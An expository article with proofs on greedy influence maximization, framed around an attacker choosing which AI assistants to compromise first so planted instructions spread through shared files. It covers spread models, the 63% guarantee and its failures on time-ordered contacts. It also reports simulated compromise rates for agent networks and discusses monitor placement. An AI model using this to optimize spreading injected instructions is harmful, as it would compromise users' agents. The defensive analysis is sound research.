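# Greedy selection of the first AI agents to compromise, and whether its guarantee survives time-ordered contacts

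## Choosing the first agents to compromise: the problem and its terms

Influence maximization is the problem of choosing a few members of a network to start from so that what spreads from them reaches as many others as possible. It first arose in marketing, where companies had to decide which customers should get a free sample. Attackers face the same problem with groups of AI agents, which are AI systems that act on tasks and exchange messages or files with one another. An attacker who plants instructions in one agent may compromise others too, because the first agent can pass the instructions on in what it writes.

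Greedy selection is a simple method for choosing which agents to compromise first. It takes the agent from which the compromise spreads furthest, then repeatedly adds the agent that most extends the spread, until the budget runs out. On a fixed network, this method always achieves at least about 63% of the best possible spread. But agents' contacts change over time. An agent may read one file on Monday and write another on Tuesday, and a compromise can only travel forward in time. Whether the guarantee still holds depends on the details of how the compromise spreads.

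### From customers to computers

In 2001, Domingos and Richardson proposed in *Mining the Network Value of Customers* that a company should value a customer by more than her own purchases. Her "network value" is the expected profit from the people she may influence to buy, directly or through others. Their follow-up, *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing*, used influence networks mined from data to choose a whole marketing plan.

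Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, stated the problem in the form still used: given a network, a spreading rule and a number k, find the k nodes that lead to the largest expected number of adopters. They showed that finding the exact answer is NP-hard (no known method solves every large case in reasonable time) and proved the 63% guarantee for greedy selection.

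Computer security researchers studied similar networks to learn how to defend them. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) applied epidemic models to PC viruses and attributed their slower-than-exponential growth to people swapping software locally. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, reconstructed the address books of 16,881 users of a university system. If every recipient passed the virus on to everyone in their address book, which is a pessimistic assumption, a single epidemic would reach about 54% of the users. Protecting the 10% of users with the largest address books nearly eliminated the epidemic, whereas protecting users at random had little effect.

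*Blocking Adversarial Influence in Social Networks* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) then joined the two lines of work by describing an attacker who solves the marketer's problem. Malware is one of its examples. The concern is more recent for AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists network effects among the main risk factors in systems of many agents, because a small change in who connects to whom can change the behaviour of the whole group.

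### A company with thirty assistants

Suppose a company has 30 employees, each with an AI assistant that keeps a memory and reads and writes files for its user. Each assistant is a node of the network. A contact is a time when one assistant could pass something to another, such as when the second reads a file the first wrote. An assistant is compromised when it carries the attacker's instructions or goal. At the start, the attacker can directly compromise k assistants, called the seeds. The number k is the budget, which is 3 in this example.

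*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports simulations of almost exactly this situation, with 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps, and three poisoned files given to randomly chosen assistants. The compromise reached 60–80% of the assistants when they ran on the language model GPT-5.6 Luna, and 90–100% when they ran on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These figures are a baseline for an attacker who picks the first assistants at random. Picking them carefully might spread the compromise much further when the baseline is 60%, but can add very little when it is already 90–100%.

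### The spread function

The spread function f maps a set of seeds S to the expected outbreak size f(S), which is the average number of agents ever compromised, including the seeds, over the randomness of spreading. For example, if the scheduling assistant as the only seed leads to 10 compromised agents on average, and the finance assistant to 8, the two together might lead to 13 rather than 18, because both can reach some of the same agents.

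The marginal gain of a seed v is the amount by which adding it to a set S increases f, or f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S). The finance assistant's marginal gain is 8 when there are no other seeds, and 13 − 10 = 3 when the scheduling assistant is already a seed.

A spread function is monotone if adding a seed never lowers it. The numbers above are consistent with this, since 13 is more than 10 and more than 8. If the pair had averaged only 9, adding the second seed would have lowered the average by one agent. Such a drop is counterintuitive but possible when contacts have an order and agents recover.

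A spread function is submodular if a seed adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains it:

$$f(S \cup \{v\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{v\}) - f(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T \text{ and } v \notin T.$$

Here the finance assistant adds 8 to the empty set and 3 to the set that already contains the scheduling assistant, so the condition holds. If the pair had produced 20, the finance assistant's gain would have risen from 8 to 10 and the condition would fail, because each seed would make the other more valuable.

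A third candidate, the help-desk assistant, leads to only 6 compromised agents, but they are in a part of the company that the scheduling assistant never reaches. Greedy selection takes the scheduling assistant first. It then picks the help desk (gain 6) over finance (gain 3), although finance is the better seed alone. A simpler rule is to choose the hubs, the agents with the most connections. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) found that targeting hubs was the most cost-effective attack on its populations of language-model agents. But ranking agents by number of connections ignores overlap, and two hubs with the same neighbours largely duplicate each other.

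With 30 agents and three seeds there are 4,060 possible seed sets, few enough to try them all. With 300 agents and ten seeds there are more than 10¹⁸. Greedy selection needs 87 evaluations of f in the small case and 2,955 in the large one.

### How compromise spreads

Most of the spreading models need only two numbers. The transmission probability λ is the chance that a compromised agent compromises a clean one when they are in contact. The recovery probability μ is the chance, at the end of each time step, that a compromised agent stops spreading the compromise, perhaps because someone has cleared its memory.

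*Influence maximization on temporal networks* (Erkol, Mazzilli and Radicchi, 2020) combines both in one model. In each step, every compromised agent tries to compromise each clean agent it is in contact with, and each attempt succeeds with probability λ. Then every agent that was already compromised when the step began recovers with probability μ. A newly compromised agent can spread the compromise from the next step on. A recovered agent can neither spread the compromise nor catch it again. This is the SIR (susceptible, infected, recovered) model from epidemiology. With μ = 0.25, an agent can spread the compromise for four steps on average.

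At μ = 0 no agent recovers, so infection is permanent (SI). At μ = 1 each agent can spread the infection only in the step after it is compromised. This is one-shot transmission, which the literature mostly calls the independent cascade model.

In the linear threshold model, influence accumulates instead. Each agent gives its neighbours weights that add up to at most 1 and draws a random threshold between 0 and 1. It becomes compromised once the combined weight of its compromised neighbours reaches the threshold. *Influence Maximization in Social Networks* (Feng and de Raaij, 2026) gives an example in which two seeds each have weight 1/4 with a third agent, so together they compromise it with probability 1/2. The third agent has weight 1/3 with a fourth, so the expected outbreak size is 2 + 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 8/3.

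None of these models exactly fits an assistant that shares files. In one run of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file kept compromising new readers for 41 time steps. This most resembles permanent infection, except that both the file and the agent carried the compromise. An assistant whose memory had just been cleared could also be compromised again by the next infected file, which the SIR model rules out.

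### Contacts in time order

*Effective submodularity of influence maximization on temporal networks* (Erkol, Mazzilli and Radicchi, 2022) defines a temporal network as a sequence of network layers over the same agents, one per time step. The order of the layers matters even with three agents and two contacts.

Suppose assistants A and B are in contact on Monday, and B and C on Tuesday. A compromise that starts at A can reach B on Monday and C on Tuesday. If the two days are swapped, it can't reach C, because B and C have their only contact before B is compromised. Holme and Saramäki (2011), in *Temporal Networks*, use a case of this kind to show the information lost when an analyst merges all contacts into one static map, which connects A to C through B whatever the order. The compromise can spread only along what Holme and Saramäki (2021), in *Temporal Networks as a Modeling Framework*,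 call a time-respecting path, a chain of contacts in which each comes later than the one before.

The best seed can change too. With λ = 0.5 and a single seed, the expected outbreak sizes come out as follows.

| Model | Seed | A–B first, then B–C | B–C first, then A–B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent infection (μ = 0) | A | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| | B | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| | C | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| One-shot transmission (μ = 1) | A | 1.75 | 1.00 |
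| | B | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| | C | 1.00 | 1.75 |

Under permanent infection, B is the best seed in either order. Under one-shot transmission, the best seed is A in the first order and C in the second, although one would choose B from the static map because it is the only agent with two contacts.

All seeds here start at the first step. *Diffusion Models for Influence Maximization on Temporal Networks* (Zahoor, Gillani and Bashir, 2025) defines a wider version of the problem in which each seed also has its own starting time. This gives the attacker more power. For example, under one-shot transmission, when the B–C contact comes first, holding A back until the second day raises its outbreak from 1 to 1.5.

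### Measuring an outbreak

Exact calculation of f is out of reach for networks of any size. Zahoor and colleagues note that it is #P-hard under both one-shot transmission and the linear threshold model, which makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP-hard puzzle. So researchers simulate. For a company of N agents, the outbreak size in simulated run q, as a share of all agents, is

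$$O_q(S) = \frac{\text{number of agents compromised or recovered at the end of run } q}{N},$$

and the average over Q runs estimates the expected outbreak size:

$$f(S) \;\approx\; N \cdot \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} O_q(S).$$

Erkol and colleagues used Q = 2,000 runs for most of their results. If the outbreak size varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 agents, the average over 2,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.2 agents. That is precise enough to tell a gain of 6 agents from a gain of 3, but not to rank two candidates whose gains differ by 0.1 agents.

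The more familiar measure of an epidemic is the reproduction number, the average number of others that one case infects in a population where everyone is still susceptible. An outbreak can grow if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between language-model agents, gives a rough threshold of this type. If each contact transmits an idea with probability p, the idea tends to spread exponentially once agents interact with more than 1/p others, which is more than five when p = 0.2.

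A threshold does not determine the size of an outbreak. In *Beyond $R_0$*, Hébert-Dufresne, Althouse and colleagues (2020) point out that influenza in 1918 and Ebola in West Africa in 2014 had similar reproduction numbers, between one and two, yet Ebola infected about a thousandth as many people. Better healthcare and changes in behaviour explain part of the gap. Another part is that most people with Ebola infected nobody while a few infected more than ten. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues conclude that once such differences between individuals are taken into account, the reproduction number has no direct relationship to the size of an outbreak.

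Assistants differ in the same way. In the 30-agent runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, agents compromised early each compromised 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, but 53% of all compromised agents compromised no others, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. An attacker choosing seeds, or a defender trying to anticipate the choice, needs to know which agents are far from average, and the average itself doesn't show this.

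Expected outbreak size hides how much outcomes vary between runs. One seed set might compromise 10 agents every time, while another might compromise 28 in a third of runs and only the seed itself in the rest. Both average 10, but a company that can absorb the loss of 10 assistants and not 28 could withstand only the first in every run. Such variation is normal. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues stress that an outbreak may die out early by chance even with a reproduction number above 1. Erkol and colleagues locate the critical transmission probability, where outbreaks start to take over the network, at the value of λ for which the standard deviation of outbreak size is largest relative to the mean. They ran their seed-selection tests near that point, so their averages cover very uneven outcomes.

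The plain count also treats all agents as equal, but a compromised payroll assistant may do more damage than ten assistants that book meeting rooms. This is easier to fix. Kempe and colleagues give each node a weight and maximize the expected total weight of the nodes reached. If payroll has weight 10 and every other assistant has weight 1, an outbreak of eight agents that includes payroll scores 17, while an outbreak of twelve without it scores 12. The weighted function is submodular whenever the unweighted one is, so greedy selection keeps its guarantee.

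The measured compromise rate also depends on how "compromised" is defined. In the smaller test companies in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 98% of assistants running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the attacker's goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the instructions to pass it on.

### Why a defender computes the attacker's best choice

A defender who protects some agents changes the network that the attacker faces, and the attacker can then choose again. Jia and colleagues model this as a game in which the defender moves first and blocks a set D of at most k_D agents. The attacker sees what is left and picks the best k seeds:

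$$\min_{|D| \le k_D} \;\; \max_{|S| \le k} \; f(S \mid D).$$

The defender has to solve the attacker's problem, the inner maximum, for every set of protections under consideration. Checking the protections against random seeds, or against last year's incident, would test them against a weaker attacker.

The calculation assumes that the attacker knows every contact, including future ones, and the values of λ and μ. Real attackers know less. Richardson and Domingos (2002) already allowed for partial knowledge of the network and for the cost of gathering it. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), which studies how a few malicious agents mislead a network of others, the attacker knows nothing about the topology. The budget is also a simplification, since it treats every assistant as equally easy to reach, and one that reads mail from outside the company is surely easier to reach than one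 that does not. A defender can accept the assumption of an over-informed attacker because it errs on the safe side. But errors in the defender's contact records or choice of spreading model can push the estimate in either direction.

The 63% guarantee also gives the defender an upper limit on the expected damage. Suppose greedy selection finds three seeds that compromise 12 agents on average. If the guarantee holds, no three seeds can average more than 12 / 0.63, or about 19. Without it, the defender knows only that the most damaging three seeds average at least 12, and they might compromise far more.

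## Proof for a fixed network: why greedy selection reaches 63% of the best

The guarantee rests on two facts. The first is that the spread function on a fixed network is monotone and submodular. The second is that greedy selection does well on any function with these two properties, whether or not it involves networks. Kempe and colleagues proved the first fact and took the second from a general theorem of 1978. Time-ordered contacts can invalidate only the first, so we need to examine what its proof uses.

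### Drawing the transmissions in advance

In one-shot transmission, an assistant gets only one attempt at each reader of its files. We can decide each attempt with a coin that lands heads with probability λ, and because there is only one attempt, it makes no difference whether we flip the coin at that moment or before the outbreak begins. Suppose we flip every coin beforehand and keep only the connections whose coin landed heads, called live edges. The outbreak is then the set of agents that can be reached from the seeds along live edges. The flips don't depend on the seeds, so we can use one draw to compare all possible seed sets.

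Recovery adds little difficulty on a fixed network. We draw in advance how many steps each agent would stay able to spread after its compromise, and how many steps a transmission would take over each connection. A connection is live if the transmission succeeds before the agent recovers, which has probability 0.8 when λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. Connections out of the same agent are no longer independent, because they all depend on when that agent recovers. The proof doesn't require independence, but it does require the network to stay the same. When contacts change over time, a connection might be live if the agent is compromised on Monday but dead if it is compromised on Tuesday.

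The proof needs an extra step for the linear threshold model, because drawing the thresholds in advance doesn't guarantee submodularity. Feng and de Raaij give the example of an agent with threshold 2/3 and three neighbours whose weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/6. Adding the neighbour with weight 1/6 to one of the others brings the total to 5/12, which is too low to compromise the agent. Adding it to both brings the total to exactly 2/3 and compromises the agent. For this threshold, the last neighbour adds more to the larger set than to the smaller one, which submodularity rules out.

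Kempe and colleagues found a different way to choose live connections at random that gives each possible outbreak the same probability as random thresholds do. Each agent picks at most one of its incoming connections, with probability equal to the connection's weight, and only that connection is live. If an agent's compromised neighbours have a total weight of 1/2, the chance that it picked one of them is 1/2, which is also the chance that a random threshold is at or below 1/2. They revealed the picks step by step and showed that the probabilities match at every step, so the outbreak can again be treated as the set of agents reachable through live connections.

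### Why reachability has diminishing returns

Fix one draw X of the live edges, and let R_X(v) be the set of agents that v can reach, including v itself. The outbreak from a seed set S has size

$$f_X(S) = \Big|\bigcup_{v \in S} R_X(v)\Big|.$$

This is a coverage function, which counts how much a group of sets covers together. It is monotone because adding a set can't uncover anything. To see that it is submodular, let S be part of a larger seed set T, and add a seed v to both. Adding v to T gains the agents that v reaches and T does not. S doesn't reach those agents either, so adding v to S gains at least as many.

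The spread function is the average of these coverage functions over all draws:

$$f(S) = \sum_X \Pr[X]\, f_X(S).$$

Both properties are inequalities that hold in every draw. They still hold when we multiply each one by the probability of its draw, which is never negative, and add the results. So f is monotone and submodular too.

### The greedy bound

Let S* be the best set of k seeds, and let S_i be the first i seeds that greedy selection takes. Then

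$$f(S^*) \;\le\; f(S^* \cup S_i) \;\le\; f(S_i) + \sum_{v \in S^*} \big[f(S_i \cup \{v\}) - f(S_i)\big] \;\le\; f(S_i) + k\,\big[f(S_{i+1}) - f(S_i)\big].$$

The left inequality follows from monotonicity, since adding greedy selection's seeds S_i to the best set S* can't lower the spread. The middle one follows from submodularity. If we add the members of S* to S_i one after another, each adds at most what it would have added to S_i alone. The right inequality holds because greedy selection takes the seed with the largest marginal gain, so no member of S* would have added more.

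Rearranging gives

$$f(S^*) - f(S_{i+1}) \;\le\; \Big(1 - \frac1k\Big)\big(f(S^*) - f(S_i)\big).$$

Each choice therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best result. After k choices, at most a fraction (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left, so

$$f(S_k) \;\ge\; \Big[1 - \Big(1 - \frac1k\Big)^k\Big] f(S^*).$$

The guarantee is 100% for one seed, 75% for two, 70.4% for three and 65.1% for ten. As k grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

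For the company with 30 assistants and three seeds, this lowers the defender's upper limit from 19 to about 17. If greedy selection's three seeds compromise 12 agents on average, no three seeds can average more than 12 / 0.704. The middle of the chain often gives a still lower limit, because it uses the actual gains. Suppose that after greedy selection has finished, the three largest gains from adding another seed are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 agents. Then no three seeds can average more than 12 + 2.5 = 14.5. A defender can compute this limit with one more round of evaluations.

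The chain also shows how the guarantee can break. Without monotonicity, greedy selection may choose a seed that lowers the value of the best set when added to it, and the left inequality then fails. If submodularity doesn't hold, two seeds that add almost nothing separately may add a great deal together, and greedy selection can miss them because it evaluates only one additional seed at a time.

### An example where greedy selection misses the best pair

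Suppose that A, B and C can compromise some of six other agents with certainty, and that those six can't spread the compromise further.

| Seeds | Agents compromised | Outbreak size |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| B | B, 1, 2, 5 | 4 |
| C | C, 3, 4, 6 | 4 |
| A and B | A, B, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 7 |
| A and C | A, C, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 7 |
| B and C | B, C, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 8 |

With a budget of two, greedy selection first takes A, the best single seed. Either B or C would then add two agents, for a total of 7. The best pair, B and C, reaches 8, but greedy selection misses it because it can't drop A. Its result is 87.5% of the best, above the guaranteed 75%.

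A larger version comes much closer to the guarantee. Suppose B compromises 100 assistants, C compromises another 100, and A compromises 51 of B's and 50 of C's. Counting the seeds, A's outbreak has 102 agents and the other two have 101 each, so greedy selection starts with A. It can then add at most 51 agents, by choosing C, for a total of 153. B and C together reach 202, so the ratio is 75.7%. On directed networks with one-shot transmission, examples of this kind exist for every k, so no closer analysis of greedy selection can raise the bound (Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu, *Limitations of Greed*, 2020).

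### Why no efficient method can promise more

Finding the best seeds exactly is NP-hard because set cover, a classic hard problem, is a special case. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether some k sets in a collection together cover every element. Feng and de Raaij represent each set by an agent that is certain to compromise the agents representing its elements. With t elements, some k seeds compromise t + k agents exactly when some k of the sets cover every element. A fast method for finding the best seeds would therefore also solve set cover quickly.

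That still leaves room for a method that always gets, say, 90% of the best. Feige showed in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (1998) that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for coverage problems can guarantee a share of the best coverage that exceeds 1 − 1/e by any fixed margin. P = NP would mean that all such hard problems have efficient solutions. Kempe and colleagues extended the limit to outbreaks by making many copies of each element, so that the seeds themselves hardly affect the count.

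Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, had already shown what extra computation can buy. One can try every possible set of q starting seeds, complete each one greedily and keep the best result. This guarantees a share of

$$1 - \frac{k-q}{k}\Big(\frac{k-q-1}{k-q}\Big)^{k-q},$$

and no method with the same order of computation can guarantee more. With three seeds, trying each of the 30 assistants as the starting seed raises the guarantee from 70.4% to 83.3%, for roughly 30 times the work. That is a good bargain for a small company, although with only 4,060 possible sets it could also evaluate all of them.

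These limits concern the worst possible networks. Schoenebeck and colleagues cite a result by Khanna and Lucier that greedy selection beats 1 − 1/e by a constant margin when every connection transmits equally well both ways and transmission is one-shot. Under the linear threshold model, Schoenebeck and colleagues found that the margin on undirected networks shrinks to zero as k grows. Khanna and Lucier's result is of little use for assistants that share files, because a compromise passes from the writer to the reader and not back.

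### Simulation error and faster algorithms

The proof assumes exact values of f, which are #P-hard to compute. Even a network with 100 possible connections has 2¹⁰⁰ sets of live edges to average over, more than 10³⁰. Estimating f by simulation lowers the guarantee to 1 − 1/e − ε, and more runs make ε as small as one likes.

In *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time*, Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues (2012) show that if the estimate for every set of up to k seeds is within δ agents of the truth, greedy selection loses at most 2δ agents beyond the usual guarantee. The factor of two arises because the estimate may be too low for the best set and too high for the chosen one. If every estimate is within half an agent, for example, the extra loss is at most one agent.

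This argument requires the estimated function itself to be submodular. Using the same draws of live edges for every seed set ensures this, because the estimate is then an average of coverage functions. With fresh simulations for each candidate, a seed can appear by chance to add more to a set than to one of its subsets.

Submodularity also lets greedy selection skip some evaluations. A candidate's gain cannot grow as seeds are added, so its gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its current gain. If that limit is below the best gain already found in the current round, greedy selection doesn't need to evaluate the candidate again in that round. Kempe and colleagues credit this shortcut, known as CELF, to Leskovec and colleagues. It keeps the guarantee but doesn't improve the worst-case running time.

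Borgs and colleagues made a larger gain by running the outbreak backwards. Their method, reverse sampling, has three steps:

1. Choose an agent at random, and trace the live edges backwards from it to find every agent that could have compromised it. This is called a reverse-reachable set.
2. Repeat this many times.
3. Choose seeds greedily so that they hit as many of the reverse-reachable sets as possible.

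It works because a seed set compromises the chosen agent exactly when it contains a member of that agent's reverse-reachable set. Averaged over all n agents, this gives

$$f(S) = n \cdot \Pr[\,S \text{ hits a random reverse-reachable set}\,].$$

If three seeds hit 400 of 1,000 such sets in a company of 30, their estimated outbreak size is 30 × 0.4 = 12. The same 1,000 sets can be used to evaluate every candidate in every round, whereas forward simulation requires new runs each time.

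For a network with n agents and m connections, the running time is of order (m + n) k ε⁻² log n. Earlier methods with the same guarantee needed time of order at least mnk. The factor k remains because the samples must be accurate for all the roughly n^k possible seed sets at once. The conference version of the paper claimed a running time without this factor, as Seddighin (2026) points out in *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time*, and a later version corrected the claim. Seddighin shows that the correction was necessary. On some networks, the original algorithm's share of the best result falls roughly as k^(−1/4) if it is stopped after a nearly linear number of steps.

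Seddighin's own algorithm, from September 2026, removes the factor while keeping the guarantee of 1 − 1/e − ε. It chooses seeds in a small number of phases. At the start of each phase, it draws new reverse-reachable sets that contain none of the seeds chosen so far, so every sample helps estimate what further seeds would add. A cap on the length of each search limits the computation.

Zhang (2026) reached the same result independently in *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time*, working with the AI model GPT-6 Astra, and credits Seddighin with being first. Zhang sets aside a small share of the budget for randomly chosen seeds, favouring agents with many incoming connections. A backward search can stop as soon as it meets one of these seeds, because the final seed set is then certain to hit that sample. The running time has a factor of ε⁻³ instead of ε⁻². Ignoring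 constants and logarithms, the new method is therefore faster only when k is larger than 1/ε, which is ten seeds at ε = 0.1. Any of these methods is fast enough for 30 assistants, but the difference matters for platforms with millions of agents and a budget that grows with them.

### Other measures of harm

The proof still holds when agents have different weights, as long as none is negative, but expected harm is harder to estimate when a heavily weighted agent is rarely compromised. Suppose the payroll assistant has weight 10,000 and a given seed leads to its compromise in one of every 10,000 runs on average. It adds 1 to the expected harm, as much as an assistant with weight 1 that is compromised in every run. But there is an 82% chance that 2,000 simulated runs will include no case in which the payroll assistant is compromised.

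Negative weights break the proof. Suppose compromising one assistant sets off an alarm, so the attacker counts it as −5. If A and B would each compromise it, adding B to the empty set lowers the total by 5, while adding B when A is already a seed changes nothing. B therefore adds more to the larger set, and adding a seed can lower the total, so neither property holds.

A defender may care only about how far the compromise spreads before a certain time, such as the next scheduled memory wipe. *Time-Critical Influence Maximization in Social Networks with Time-Delayed Diffusion Process* (Chen, Lu and Zhang, 2018) covers this case. In its model, a compromised agent meets each clean neighbour with some probability in each step and gets one attempt to compromise it, at their first meeting. Only agents compromised by the deadline count. Chen and colleagues draw all the meetings and the outcomes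 of all the attempts in advance. Each seed then reaches a fixed set of agents by the deadline, and several seeds together reach the union of their sets, so this is again a coverage problem. A similar idea, with one copy of each agent per time step, leads to the time-expanded graph used for time-ordered contacts.

The deadline has to be fixed beforehand, though. If a bigger outbreak makes the security team respond sooner, an extra seed can cut the outbreak short, and the proof no longer applies.

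The proof fails when seed sets are judged by the chance that an outbreak reaches a given size. In the small example, suppose the measure is the chance that at least 8 agents are compromised. For C alone that chance is 0, so C adds nothing to the empty set, but adding C to B raises the chance from 0 to 1. *Minimizing Seed Set Selection with Probabilistic Coverage Guarantee in a Social Network* (2014) gives further counterexamples, including one for the outbreak size that a seed set reaches with a given probability. The paper instead assumes that outbreak sizes stay close to their average and works with the average. That assumption is weakest near the critical transmission probability, where outcomes vary most. A company that could absorb the loss of 10 assistants but not 28 cares about the chance that an outbreak reaches a given size, and greedy selection has no guarantee for that measure.

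### From single agents to the whole network

Live edges don't cover every plausible way an agent might respond to its neighbours. Kempe and colleagues describe an agent with four neighbours, where the first two to try each succeed with probability 1/2 and any later attempt fails. An assistant that becomes wary after two suspicious messages might behave this way. A single neighbour compromises the agent half the time, and any two, three or four together compromise it three quarters of the time.

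No lottery over live edges can reproduce these numbers. All four neighbours fail with probability 1/4, so the draw with no live edges must have probability 1/4. Any two neighbours also both fail with probability 1/4, and that draw already accounts for the full 1/4, so every other possible draw is missing at most one edge. Each neighbour alone fails with probability 1/2, so the draw missing only its edge must have probability 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. There are four such draws, and together with the draw that has no live edges, their probabilities add up to 5/4, which is impossible.

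The spread function is still submodular. Mossel and Roch (2009), in *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks*, proved a much more general theorem, which Kempe and colleagues had conjectured. Each agent v has a response function g_v(C), the probability that v has yielded once all the agents in C carry the compromise, which is 0 when C is empty. If every g_v is monotone and submodular, then so is the expected outbreak size. In other words, if each further exposure adds less to an agent's chance of yielding, each further seed adds less to the expected outbreak.

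The theorem also covers any harm measure that is a monotone and submodular function of the final set of compromised agents, such as the number of departments with at least one compromised assistant. It does not cover a measure that counts harm only when both the payroll assistant and the assistant that approves payments are compromised, because compromising either one adds more harm when the other is already compromised.

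To prove the theorem, Mossel and Roch compare the outbreaks that start from four seed sets: A, B, the seeds they share, and all the seeds of both. They link the random thresholds of the four outbreaks so that the one from the shared seeds stays inside both the outbreak from A and the outbreak from B, and the one from all the seeds stays inside the union of those two. Submodularity then follows by counting. Using identical thresholds in all four guarantees only the first condition, so they add the seeds in stages, first the shared ones, then the rest of A, then the rest of B, and mirror what is left of each threshold in the last stage. Staging is valid because influence never lapses in their model, so the final outbreak doesn't depend on when a seed enters, though it may when contacts are time-ordered.

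The condition on single agents fails when an agent yields only after several exposures. *Think Globally, Act Locally* (2020) studies the standard model of this kind, r-complex contagion, in which a node becomes infected exactly when at least r of its neighbours are infected. With r = 2, the first compromised neighbour has no effect on an agent, and the second compromises it.

Suppose 20 cautious assistants act on an instruction only if they get it from both P and Q. Elsewhere, R and R′ can each compromise four less careful assistants. P or Q alone compromises no one else, so greedy selection with two seeds picks R and R′ and compromises 10 agents, while P and Q together would compromise 22. With 200 cautious assistants, greedy selection still compromises only 10 agents out of a possible 202, or 5% of the best, and this percentage keeps falling as the cautious group grows.

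The linear threshold model avoids this only because it draws the thresholds at random, so that on average each unit of weight adds the same chance of compromise. With fixed thresholds, Kempe and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard even to get within a factor n^(1−ε) of the best result, for any ε > 0. They started from a set cover problem, with an agent for each element, and added a large group of agents that are compromised only when every element agent has been. The seeds therefore compromise the whole group if they cover every element, and none of it otherwise. Any method that came within that factor could tell these two cases apart and so solve set cover. *Beyond Worst-Case (In)approximability of Nonsubmodular Influence Maximization* (2017) obtains the same factor with a different construction.

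Mossel and Roch add that their condition can't be weakened if it has to cover every network. For any response function without diminishing returns, one can build a network whose spread function lacks them too. The network needs only one agent with that response, watching a group of agents that never influence one another. In other networks, the guarantee can still hold despite such an agent, since its effect may be small compared with everything else the seeds reach.

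## Proofs and counterexamples for time-ordered contacts

On a fixed network, an outbreak consists of everything the seeds can reach through connections drawn in advance. The same idea works for time-ordered contacts when infection is permanent, and under a few other spreading rules. It fails when compromised agents eventually stop spreading for good, because an extra seed can cause an agent to be compromised so early that it stops spreading before its most important contacts.

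### The time-expanded graph

A time-expanded graph has one copy of each agent for the start of the first day and one for the end of every day, so thirty assistants over five days have 180 copies. A waiting arrow runs from each copy of an agent to that agent's next copy. It represents a compromise that lasts through the day. If an assistant reads another's file on day t, a contact arrow runs from the writer's copy at the end of day t − 1 to the reader's copy at the end of day t. All arrows point forward in time, so every path in the graph follows the order of the contacts.

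We return to assistants A, B and C, with A and B in contact on Monday and B and C in contact on Tuesday. A₀ is A's copy at the start, A₁ and A₂ are its copies at the end of Monday and Tuesday, and the copies of B and C are numbered the same way. The path A₀ → B₁ → C₂ shows how a compromise gets from A to C. If the contacts swap days, the path from A₀ runs through A₁ to B₂ and ends there, so a compromise can't get from A to C.

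To model chance, we flip a coin for each contact arrow and delete the arrow if the transmission fails. Under permanent infection, all waiting arrows stay. An agent is then compromised at the end of day t exactly when a path leads from some seed's first copy to that agent's copy for day t. We prove this by induction on t. It is true at the start, when only the seeds are compromised. Suppose it is true at the end of day t − 1. An agent is compromised at the end of day t exactly when it was already compromised a day earlier or a compromised agent transmitted to it on day t. The waiting arrow into its day-t copy represents the first case, and the remaining contact arrows into that copy represent the second. No other arrows lead there, so the statement is also true for day t.

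An agent is compromised at some point exactly when its last copy can be reached from a seed's first copy. The rest of the proof for a fixed network therefore applies unchanged, and greedy selection keeps its full guarantee.

In this argument, each contact has its own coin, so the transmission probability can differ between pairs and from day to day, for example 0.5 on weekdays and 0.05 at weekends. But the probability must not depend on how many other agents are already compromised, because the coins would then depend on the choice of seeds.

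*Maximizing the Extent of Spread in a Dynamic Network* (Habiba and Berger-Wolf, 2007) was an early paper to extend the guarantee to changing networks. It showed that the problem is still NP-hard and gave a method that guarantees 1 − 1/e of the best result for two common spreading models, which Erkol and colleagues identify as permanent infection and the linear threshold model.

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Cascade Model for Analyzing Spread in Evolving Networks*, allow a compromise to pass through several agents within one time interval, which only requires extra arrows between copies for the same day. They apply the result to choosing agents to monitor. The starting points that can reach a set of monitors are the ones the monitors can reach when all the arrows are reversed. The number of these starting points is therefore submodular too, so a defender who picks monitors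 greedily has the same 63% guarantee as an attacker who picks seeds greedily.

Haldar and colleagues also suggest that their model can represent a limited infectious period by letting the transmission probability fall to zero after some time. Their proof covers this if the probability drops to zero on a fixed date. It doesn't cover an agent that stops spreading a set number of days after its own compromise, because that date depends on the seeds.

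### One attempt per pair, and influence that accumulates

Under permanent infection, a compromised agent gets a new attempt at every contact. This may overstate the attacker's success, because an assistant that ignores an instruction once may ignore it every time. *Diffusion Maximization in Evolving Social Networks* (Gayraud, Pitoura and Tsaparas, 2015) defines a persistent cascade, in which a compromised agent gets only one attempt at each other agent, at their first contact after its own compromise. With λ = 0.5, a compromised agent that meets a clean one three times transmits with probability 0.5 in the persistent cascade, compared with 0.875 with a new attempt at each meeting.

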